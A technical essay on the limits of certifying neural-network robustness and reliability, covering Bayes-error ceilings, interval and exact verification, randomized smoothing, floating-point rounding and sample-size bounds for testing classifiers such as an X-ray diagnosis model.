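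In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun tried to calculate a limit for the distribution itself. They conclude that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 cannot exceed 67.49%, and report that the best published figure rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. If they are right, better training or proof methods can add less than five percentage points to the 2023 figure.

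The argument starts from the fact that a classifier robust at x must give the label of x to every point within ε of x. In effect, this spreads the label of each input over its neighbourhood. Doing this for every input turns the data distribution D into a blurred distribution. To sample from the blurred distribution, one draws a pair (x, y) from D and replaces x with a random point within ε of it, keeping the label y.

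Blurring mixes previously separate labels near the border between two classes. Zhang and Sun prove that blurring can raise the Bayes error but never lower it, because adding noise, like shrinking an X-ray, cannot add information about the label.

They then add a second source of error. In the blurred distribution, each point has a most likely class, and these classes divide the inputs into regions. A classifier that follows these regions cannot be robust at a point within ε of two of them, so their formula counts every such point as an error. Everywhere else, it counts only the probability that the most likely class is wrong. The sum is their minimum error, and 100% minus the sum is their ceiling.

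The lowest possible error under altered inputs has been calculated for four datasets. Moons and Chan are artificial sets of two-dimensional points, each with two classes, and the other two are Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When each coordinate could change by up to 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error of Moons from 8.54% to 9.24% and Chan's from 5.39% to 9.66%. Chan's density changes sharply near the centre, and blurring changed which class was more likely there.

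The second source of error was much larger on Moons, where the full formula gave a minimum error of 14.28%, limiting certified accuracy to 85.72%. A network the paper trained for certification reached 84.24%. On the two image datasets, the formula's minimum was at least six times the estimated Bayes error. The paper's own CIFAR-10 network reached a certified accuracy of 60.12%, also below the limit for that dataset.

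### What the blurring argument proves

A classifier fails to be robust at x if even one point in the neighbourhood of x is harmful. The error rate on the blurred distribution is an average over the neighbourhood, so a classifier can have a low error rate and still have a harmful point near every input. It therefore does not quite follow that robust training aims at the blurred distribution.

The inequality between the two is still valid. If a classifier is correct under every allowed change to x, it is also correct under a random one, so its average loss over the neighbourhood never exceeds its worst-case loss. Its error under attack is therefore at least its error on the blurred distribution, which is at least the Bayes error of that distribution. This holds for every classifier, so the blurred Bayes error is a lower bound on R*(ε).

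The bound from the blurred Bayes error is often weak, because it assumes an adversary who alters inputs at random, whereas the adversary in the transport theorem moves the two classes towards each other. For Moons, the ceiling proved from the blurred Bayes error is 90.76%, which leaves the trained network about 6.5 points of room to improve, instead of the 1.5 points suggested by the full formula. Zhang and Sun do not report blurred Bayes errors for Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, so the 67.49% figure depends entirely on the full formula.

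### The formula behind the 67.49%

The full formula describes only the classifier that picks the most likely class after blurring, so it does not give a lower limit for all classifiers. It also tests that classifier on inputs that have already been blurred, and therefore applies the budget twice. Blurring moves an input by up to ε, and the test then checks whether a further move of up to ε could change the answer.

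Suppose, for example, that every input of one class is at −1.25, every input of the other is at 1.25, and the budget is 1. A boundary at 0 classifies every input correctly, even after any allowed change, so the minimum robust error is zero. Blurring spreads the upper class evenly from 0.25 to 2.25 and the lower class evenly from −2.25 to −0.25. The formula counts every blurred point within 1 of both ranges as an error. These are the points from 0.25 to 0.75 and from −0.75 to −0.25, so the formula gives a minimum error of 25% instead of zero.

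The two bell curves centred on −2 and 2 give the same verdict in a less artificial case:

| Budget | Least robust error | Bayes error after blurring | Zhang and Sun's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

The blurred Bayes error is below the true minimum in every case, as a lower limit must be. The formula gives a value above the true minimum whenever the budget is positive. With a budget of 1, for example, a simple boundary at 0 has an error of 15.9% under attack, which is lower than the formula allows.

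A second paper by Zhang and Sun, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), restates the formula as an exact minimum over all classifiers. Both examples contradict that statement, so the 67.49% would not be a proven ceiling even if the distribution of CIFAR-10 images were known exactly.

The comparison with trained networks cannot show that the first paper's ceilings are correct. All the certified accuracies in the paper are below its ceilings, but they would also be below any higher ceiling. Poor training or incomplete proof methods could also explain why the networks fall short.

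### Estimating a density in 3,072 dimensions

The distribution of CIFAR-10 images is not known exactly, so Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each sampled image and adds up the bumps. The method works well in two dimensions, but the density of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072, one for each colour value in an image, and the training set has 5,000 images per class.

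For smooth densities, the mean squared error of this method shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many samples. In 3,072 dimensions, it takes 2⁷⁶⁹ times as many, a number with 232 digits.

With so few images, the width of the bumps largely determines how much the classes overlap. Narrow bumps isolate every image and leave almost no overlap, while wide bumps merge the classes. Zhang and Sun do not report the width they used.

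Pydi and Jog centred a Gaussian on each cat and dog image in CIFAR-10 and calculated lower limits on the error when an adversary can move an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3. With Gaussians of zero width, which leaves only the images themselves, the limit was zero. With a standard deviation of half the average distance between a cat and a dog image, it was 25%. They intended the wider Gaussians as a model of training on noisy copies of the images, so the 25% applies to that noisy task. If we instead treated the Gaussians as an estimate of the true distribution, the same images could give either limit, depending on the width we chose.

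### Writing off uncertain inputs

Zhang and Sun also propose a stricter definition of robustness. The usual definition requires the classifier to give every altered copy of x the label of x. The stricter one also requires the classifier's output to match every possible label of every naturally occurring input within ε of x. If an input has two possible labels, the output can match at most one of them, so no classifier is robust at that input or anywhere within ε of it.

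Under this definition, the lowest possible error is at least the probability of drawing an input with an uncertain label, however slight the uncertainty. In the earlier table of 1,000 patients, each of the three X-ray appearances occurs both with and without pneumonia. The Bayes error is 6%, but the stricter definition gives an error of 100% even if no adversary alters an image. Every clear X-ray counts as an error because 1% of the patients with clear X-rays have pneumonia.

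The experiments show the same effect. When Zhang and Sun checked the trained networks against the labels of sampled neighbours, accuracy on Moons fell from 84.24% to almost zero. The classes in Moons have Gaussian noise, so every point has some chance of belonging to either class, and a larger sample finds more neighbours whose labels differ from the network's prediction. Accuracy fell from 73.78% to 41.66% on Fashion-MNIST and from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sun take such large drops as a sign that the definition of robustness may need rethinking.

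Published figures for certified accuracy are not normally based on the stricter definition, so limits derived from it do not apply to them. Zhang and Sun acknowledge this and derive the 67.49% from the usual definition.

Pydi and Jog discuss an alternative definition of error, which compares the classifier's answer on an altered input with the true label of that altered input instead of the label of the original. If every input has one true label, a classifier that always gives that label has zero error at any budget. This definition suits cases where an alteration can change the right answer, but it requires a true label for every altered image, which nobody has. The usual definition avoids this requirement by assuming that alterations within the budget never change the right answer.

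### Separated classes and surviving attacks

Two findings from outside this line of work suggest that 67.49% is too low. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard collections, including CIFAR-10. The closest pairs were more than twice as far apart as the budgets researchers normally use, so no two images of different classes could be altered into the same image within those budgets. A classifier that gives each altered image the label of the nearest original would therefore be right every time. On that sample, the lowest possible robust error at a budget of 2/255 is zero.

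Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty about the label is inevitable. They point out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed about more than a third of them. The first point is fair, and a separated sample cannot refute it. The relabelling is weaker support, because networks can predict the original labels much better than that disagreement would imply. Showing that some uncertainty is inevitable is also far from showing that an error of 32.51% is.

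The other finding comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of strong attacks. The attacks had a budget of 8/255, which allows every change that 2/255 does and larger ones too.

The 73.71% accuracy under attack is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 67.49% for any classifier at 2/255, although it is not a certified accuracy, because attacks can miss harmful changes. If the ceiling were correct, strong attacks that searched changes of up to eight brightness steps would have missed a harmful change of at most two steps in about 6% of the test images.

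Bartoldson and colleagues also found evidence of a limit at the larger budget, 8/255. They showed people altered images that had fooled their best network, and the people mislabelled many of them too. They estimate that human accuracy under these attacks would level off near 90%, because some altered images no longer look like the class on their label. The assumption that alterations never change the right answer therefore sometimes fails at this budget, and a classifier that answered as people do would be marked wrong on those images.

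That 10% casts doubt on whether 100% would be a sensible target at 8/255, because a certificate would be of little use if it required the classifier to call an image a cat after the image had come to look like a dog. The 10% is not a lower limit on R*, however, since a network may detect traces of the original class that people miss.

### Random alterations

A classifier in a hospital may face sensor noise more often than deliberate attacks. The second paper by Zhang and Sun considers a weaker requirement for such cases. The classifier must label x correctly, and at most a share κ of the random alterations within the budget may change its answer. If κ is 10%, at least 90% of the altered copies must keep the label.

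The best accuracy under this requirement lies between the best accuracy against an adversary and the best ordinary accuracy, and it never falls as κ grows. Zhang and Sun also argue that the best classifier gives each input the label it gives to the majority of that input's neighbourhood. To test this, they replaced each trained network's prediction with a vote over its predictions on 100 randomly altered copies of the input. Voting improved the results by 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points in all twelve combinations of three training methods and the same four datasets.

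They then connect the two kinds of robustness. If the best classifier passes at x, it also withstands every change within a smaller radius. When each of n features may change by up to ε, that radius is

> ε × (1 − (2κ)^(1/n)).

When κ is 10% and there are two features, the smaller radius is 55% of the original radius. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values and a budget of two brightness steps, the smaller radius is about a thousandth of one step. No other digital image lies within that distance, so for images of this size, a classifier's tolerance of random changes implies almost nothing about its resistance to an adversary.

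This also explains why the weaker requirement reduces accuracy so little. Zhang and Sun derive its upper limit on accuracy by applying their earlier limit at the smaller radius, and hardly any inputs are that close to a boundary. For the image collections, the result is close to the limit on ordinary accuracy and more than 27 points above their limit against an adversary. The size of that difference is doubtful because it depends on the same flawed formula, but the difference between tested networks is also large. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255, the best network in their tests met the weaker requirement on 90.63% of images, or 90.77% with voting, while the network from their first paper had a certified accuracy of 60.12%.

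## What a proof about a single input covers

The least robust error is a limit of the task, so it applies to every classifier. A particular X-ray can also lack a certificate for narrower reasons. The classifier may change its answer within the radius, in which case no sound method can certify the X-ray, or the answer may be stable but the method fails to prove it. A better proof method helps only in the last case.

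### Carrying an interval through a network

Many proof methods replace the single input with the set of all allowed inputs, then work out which outputs that set can produce. Interval propagation, the simplest of these methods, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for every number inside the network.

Take a network with one input x and two neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone:

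> h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), score = h₁ − h₂.

The network answers "pneumonia" when the score is above 0.5. Suppose x is 2 and the adversary may change it by up to 0.2:

- x lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and so does h₁.
- h₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- The score is at least 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 and at most 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4.

Every possible score is above 0.5, so the input has a certificate of radius 0.2.

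If the adversary may change x by 0.5, the same steps put h₁ between 1.5 and 2.5, h₂ between 0.5 and 1.5, and the score between 0 and 2. The proof fails because that range includes scores below 0.5. But the true score is exactly 1 for every x above 1, and the answer changes only when x falls to 0.5. The answer at x = 2 is therefore stable for all changes smaller than 1.5, while interval propagation can certify only those smaller than 0.25. Its lower limit on the score is too low because it subtracts the largest h₂, which needs x = 2.5, from the smallest h₁, which needs x = 1.5, and no single input produces both.

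We can recover the proof in several ways. We can split the range from 1.5 to 2.5 into three equal parts and bound the score on each, which gives at least 0.67 every time. We can use a method that also tracks the fact that h₂ equals h₁ − 1 on this range. Or we can use a different network, with the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which makes the same decision for every x. Intervals give its score as exactly 1 on the whole range. Training for certification is designed to produce networks like this one, whose stability is easy to prove.

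### What interval arithmetic cannot prove

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives an example with three points on a line, where −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier could be stable at each point for every radius below 1. A small ReLU network achieves this, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it for a ReLU network of any size.

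The output of such a network would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside. ReLU networks are continuous, so the output would be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network gives the same output at two points, some interval strictly between them has a computed range that includes that output. Here that value is zero, so interval analysis cannot prove that the output stays positive on that interval.

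The theorem depends on requiring certification at every radius up to the midpoint between the classes. If we require only 99% of that distance, the obstacle disappears, because an earlier theorem guarantees a network whose computed intervals are as accurate as we like. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes that earlier theorem. But if the classes alternate along a line, no network with a single hidden layer lets intervals certify nine points at even half the distance to the midpoint.

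Mirman and colleagues offer their result as part of the explanation for low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it is probably a small part. Sampled images from different classes there are separated by more than twice the usual perturbation budgets, so certificates at those budgets do not need to reach the midpoint between classes. It seems more likely that suitable networks exist and training does not find them.

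Hwang and colleagues prove that for any robust classifier of computer-representable inputs, some network gives the same answers and can be proved robust with interval arithmetic. A computer can represent only finitely many numbers between −1 and 1, so a network's output can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero, and the continuity premise no longer holds. The theorem does not show how to learn such a network from data.

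More precise methods track relations among neurons. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), methods that treat several neurons together can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable, given a suitable network, so the three points do not limit them. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show that these methods still cannot prove some true statements about general ReLU networks. To remedy this, they either add a moderate number of specially designed neurons or divide the input region into pieces, as we did above.

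### The cost of exact verification

An exact method certifies every stable answer. One such method uses the fact that each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is linear, and a standard algorithm can quickly check whether any allowed input changes the answer. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is more than a thousand trillion for 50 neurons. Practical tools rule out most patterns early, but they are not guaranteed to do so every time.

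Deciding whether a network has a harmful input is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed harmful input quickly, but a fast method for finding one in every network would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, which is the open P versus NP question. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-complete even with one layer and one output, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) repairs flaws in earlier proofs.

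A construction by Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a logical formula made of m clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and builds a network with four neurons per clause. The largest output of the network is

> (m − the smallest possible number of unsatisfied clauses) / 3.

The output reaches m/3 if and only if some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. So a proof that the output always stays below m/3 is also a proof that no assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding whether one does is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete.

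Soltanalian tests whether verification is hard only for networks with finely tuned weights by adding a little random noise to every weight. Even with this noise, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The theorem covers the worst starting networks, so it leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify.

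Some stronger results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that listing all the linear pieces of a network is essentially the fastest exact method. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. The conclusion about the fastest method is therefore no longer supported, but the NP-completeness results are unaffected because they never depended on the hypothesis.

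The refutation does not make verification practical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing, the noisy-copy voting method of Cohen and colleagues, produces a certificate without analysing the network. The certificate covers the whole voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, but not the base classifier that labels each copy, so a hospital that runs only the base classifier has no certificate.

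With two classes, let p be the probability that the base classifier labels a noisy copy of x "pneumonia", where the noise in every pixel has standard deviation σ. If an adversary shifts x, the noisy copies all shift by the same amount. The smoothed classifier still outputs "pneumonia" as long as the base classifier gives that label to more than half of the shifted copies.

We know nothing about the base classifier except p, so we must assume the worst arrangement of its answers. By the Neyman–Pearson argument used earlier for safety gates, the worst arrangement is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Only the distance to this boundary now matters. Write Φ⁻¹(p) for the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. The boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from x, and a shift of that length leaves exactly half the cloud on each side. The certified radius is therefore

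> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

When σ is 0.5, R is 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%. With more classes, the general formula replaces Φ⁻¹(p) with half the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the most likely class's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

No method that uses only these probabilities can certify a larger radius. A real network's prediction may stay the same beyond that radius, but often not far beyond it. When Cohen and colleagues attacked certified ImageNet images, they found a change that altered the prediction within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%.

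Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower limit from n noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies and allowed a 0.1% chance that the noise drawn for an image would produce a false certificate. A hospital that certifies 10,000 X-rays this way could issue up to 10 false certificates on average. To be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 are true, it can limit the chance of a false certificate to one in ten million per X-ray. This lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ.

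The number of copies also limits the radius the method can certify. If the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere, the true radius is infinite, but at the 0.1% level even a unanimous vote certifies only 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and 3.2σ with 10,000. The computation needed grows rapidly with the radius. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most runs of the network with a formula that approximates how it behaves under noise. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. Their confidence interval covers random draws from the approximation, so the guarantee also depends on how well the approximation matches the network.

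Prediction uses fewer copies than certification, and the program abstains when the vote is close. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An adversary who stays within the certified radius can't change the winning answer, but can narrow the vote and so make the program abstain more often.

### Many small changes at once

The smoothing radius is a Euclidean distance, so changing each of d colour values by ε moves the image by ε√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If all of them change equally, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of one brightness step in each, which makes the guarantee vacuous against adversaries who alter every pixel. The same certificate also covers a change of 127 steps to a single colour value.

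Changing the type of noise does not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a wide class of noise drawn independently for each pixel, the largest certifiable change to every pixel shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) drops the independence assumption and shows that noise strong enough to certify a fixed change to every pixel, for any base classifier, must grow in proportion to √d and eventually obscures the image.

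A classifier can sometimes tolerate the extra noise on larger images. If someone enlarges a picture from 56 to 224 pixels across, averaging each block of 16 pixels recovers the original and cuts the noise to a quarter. The classifier can then tolerate four times as much noise, which exactly offsets the growth in √d. The dimension results matter most when the extra pixels carry fine detail that averaging would destroy.

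They also assume that the method uses only how often the base classifier gives each answer. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) states this assumption and mentions a method that certifies larger radii by using more information, but needs about 100 times as much computation.

### From real numbers to a running program

Most proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied how this rounding affects certificates from the formally verified certifier mentioned earlier. That certifier computes a number L that limits how fast the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input changes. If the leading class is ahead by more than L × r, no change to the input of size r can put the other class ahead. The certifier does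 its own arithmetic exactly, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

Murray found false certificates for all three image networks tested, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in the usual 32-bit format. At radii used in practice, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search found no false certificate for any test image. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most images pass the check by a wide margin.

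The result changes if the person who supplies the network is dishonest. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. The two steps cancel in exact arithmetic, but neighbouring numbers near a million are 1/16 apart in the 32-bit format, so rounding loses the small differences that decide the class. Accuracy on the digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for clothing images and 370 for CIFAR-10.

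More generally, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient inspection cannot always vouch for a model from an untrusted trainer.

Murray accounts for rounding error by calculating the largest it could be and requiring the leading class to be ahead by that much more. A second version tightens the calculation by also running the network at higher precision. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that receive a certificate, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset.

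| Test set | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Counting rounding | With high-precision run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding allowance grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 inputs are very large compared with the radius. Network size does not explain the loss, since the same architecture lost only 1.16 points on handwritten characters. The correction caused no loss in the 64-bit format but left no certificates in the 16-bit format.

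A machine-checked proof covers the theory behind this method but not the program that applies it. The method also assumes that the hardware rounds in the standard way. Exact verification of low-precision networks can be harder still. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites a proof that it is PSPACE-hard for some specifications, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP.

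### When most inputs lie near an error

In some high-dimensional spaces, even a tiny error rate puts most inputs close to an error. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a point's coordinate along any axis is typically about 0.045 from zero. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere. The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a round cap containing every point whose coordinate along one fixed axis exceeds 0.104. Since a typical point's coordinate along that axis is near zero, the point is only about 0.1 from the cap. If the error rate is one in a million, the distance is still about 0.21, whereas two random points are about 1.41 apart.

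Gilmer and colleagues used this argument to explain the errors in their experiment with two spheres. It applies to any training method that doesn't remove practically all errors. *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a similar result for images that a smooth function generates from normally distributed numbers. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2019) extends the argument to every "concentrated" space, in which any set of appreciable probability is close to almost all points. For example, if a classifier errs on 1% of strings of 10,000 random bits, flipping about 233 bits or fewer in each string is enough to turn 99% of all strings into errors.

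Real data need not be concentrated. If the images form tight clusters that are far apart, all the errors can be in one cluster, far from the images in the others. Existing certificates also show that CIFAR-10 does not behave like the sphere at a distance of two brightness steps. Networks with certified accuracy above 60% at that radius still misclassify many ordinary images, yet most test images are provably more than two steps from any error.

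Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues measured concentration in standard image collections in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019). They found some, but too little at the usual perturbation budgets to account for the weakness of the networks available at the time. The theorems are sound, but they explain only part of that weakness for these images.

### Pixel distance and meaning

The distance in a per-input certificate can be a poor measure of whether two images look the same to a doctor, though people use it as one. If a machine makes every pixel of a 224 by 224 greyscale X-ray brighter by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the image moves by a Euclidean distance of 22.4. A doctor would read it the same way, but a certificate of radius 0.5 does not cover it.

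Suppose a faint shadow darkens a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by 0.04. This moves the image by only 0.4, so the same certificate guarantees that the shadow won't change the classifier's label. If the shadow is an early sign of disease, the classifier is guaranteed to miss it. A larger radius covers more harmless changes in brightness, but it also covers more real findings that should change the label.

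We can define some sets of allowed alterations with a formula. A hospital concerned about exposure could ask for a proof covering every uniform change in brightness of up to 0.1, though that set excludes the shadow. Nobody has a formula for "every image of this patient that a competent radiologist would read the same way".

Even a perfect description of harmless changes would leave the original answer unchecked, so a missed pneumonia could still receive a certificate.

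## How much a test sample can establish

A proof about one X-ray doesn't show how often the classifier is wrong. Estimating that requires labelled cases, and the company has 10,000. The calculation is easiest when the classifier makes no errors on them.

### A clean record

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of p, and the test cases are independent draws from the data distribution D. It gets one case right with probability 1 − p and all n cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). If p is above ln(1/δ)/n, this probability is below δ. So anyone who follows the rule

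> after n cases with no errors, state that the error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n

makes a false statement with probability at most δ. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is 3/n. A clean record on 300 cases supports an error rate of at most 1%, and 3,000 clean cases support 0.1%.

If the classifier makes k errors, the bound B is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

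> the sum, over i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × Bⁱ × (1 − B)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. At any error rate above B, so few errors would be even less likely. The X-ray classifier made 50 errors in 10,000 cases. At an error rate of 0.63%, we would expect 63 errors, and the chance of 50 or fewer is 5%, so B is about 0.63%.

| Errors in 10,000 cases | Observed rate | Bound at 95% confidence |
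|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.63% |

Testing four times as many cases with the same error rate would lower the last bound to 0.56%, halving its margin above the observed rate.

### Why a cleverer analysis does not help

Suppose classifier f is right on every input. Classifier g gives the same answers except on a region of inputs with probability p, where it is always wrong. A sample of n cases misses that region with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When it does, f and g give identical answers on every test case, so a method that certifies f as having an error rate below p must also certify g, even though g's error rate is p.

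To keep the chance of a false certificate at or below δ, the sample size n must be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most δ. For small p, that takes about ln(1/δ)/p cases, the same number as in the rule for clean records, or about 3/p when δ = 0.05. A method that refused half of all clean records at random would need only about 2.3/p cases, but it would also reject half of all perfect classifiers.

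Reading the classifier's code would show that f and g differ, but not which of them is right in the region, because the correct labels depend on the patients.

The argument assumes that the cases are independent draws from D, that they are the only source of correct labels, and that the guarantee must hold for every possible D. The second assumption does not hold for the robot controller discussed earlier, because a computer can work out whether a path hits an obstacle, but it does hold for diagnosing pneumonia, where nobody can compute the correct answer.

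### Failures too rare to test for

To show at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion cases without a failure. A hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would need 30,000 years to collect them. A smaller sample can easily miss a rare fault. A classifier that fails on average once in a million cases has a 37% chance of getting through a million cases without an error.

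Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through this problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a target failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. They assumed that the software fails with the same small probability on every input, so the target corresponds to an average of 10 billion hours between failures. With one copy running, the first failure would take 1,141,550 years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, but budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies. A 95% certificate would require testing for about three times the average wait without a failure.

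Butler and Finelli found one exception. Testing takes less time if a system receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. With one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, testing takes 1.3 years. Image classifiers are in a similar position, since a computer can classify images far faster than a hospital takes them. But each test case also needs a correct label, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. For medical images, labeling is likely to limit how fast testing can go.

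According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding safety level, yet acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. The table gives the number of miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive to reach 95% confidence.

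| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive the same total number of miles.

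Kalra and Paddock treat the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, though it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate would require even more test miles. Their calculation also ignores any other reason to trust the car. A Bayesian analysis can include such reasons, but *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), which shares an author with one such analysis, states that strong claims remain hard to prove.

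### Choosing the best of twenty

The bound of 0.63% holds for a classifier that the company chose before seeing any test results. Suppose instead that it trained twenty candidates, tested them all on the same 10,000 images and kept the best, which made 50 errors. Its low error count is probably due in part to luck. If all twenty had a true error rate of 0.63% and their mistakes were unrelated, the best would typically make about 48 errors.

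The standard correction divides δ by the number of candidates. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being false, so with twenty bounds the chances could add up to 100%. If the company computes each bound at 99.75% confidence, the chances add up to at most 5%, and all twenty bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. The winner's bound rises from 0.63% to 0.73%. If the winner made no test errors, its bound doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%.

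The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates because it depends on the logarithm of that number. With a million candidates, the bound would be 0.17% if the selected one made no errors on the test. But the correction works only if the list of candidates is fixed before anyone sees a test result. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) state the general theorem and show how to extend it to developers who learn from the test as they go.

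Suppose the company builds its twenty models one after another and learns after each test only whether the new model beat the best so far. The first model always counts as an improvement. Each later answer can be yes or no, and the next model may depend on all the answers so far. Across all possible sequences of answers, there are at most 2¹⁹, or 524,288, models that the company could submit. Dividing δ by that number raises the bound for a winner with 50 errors to about 0.97%. If the developers see the exact number of errors each time, there are many more possible sequences, and the same method gives about 3.1%. Both figures assume that the developers learn about the test images only through these test results.

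More careful methods can lower these figures, but reusing a test sample can produce misleading scores. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random on a balanced two-class test of 10,000 images. About half score slightly above 50% by luck. The developer reverses the answers of the others and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote scores about 60% on the test sample but only about 50% on fresh images.

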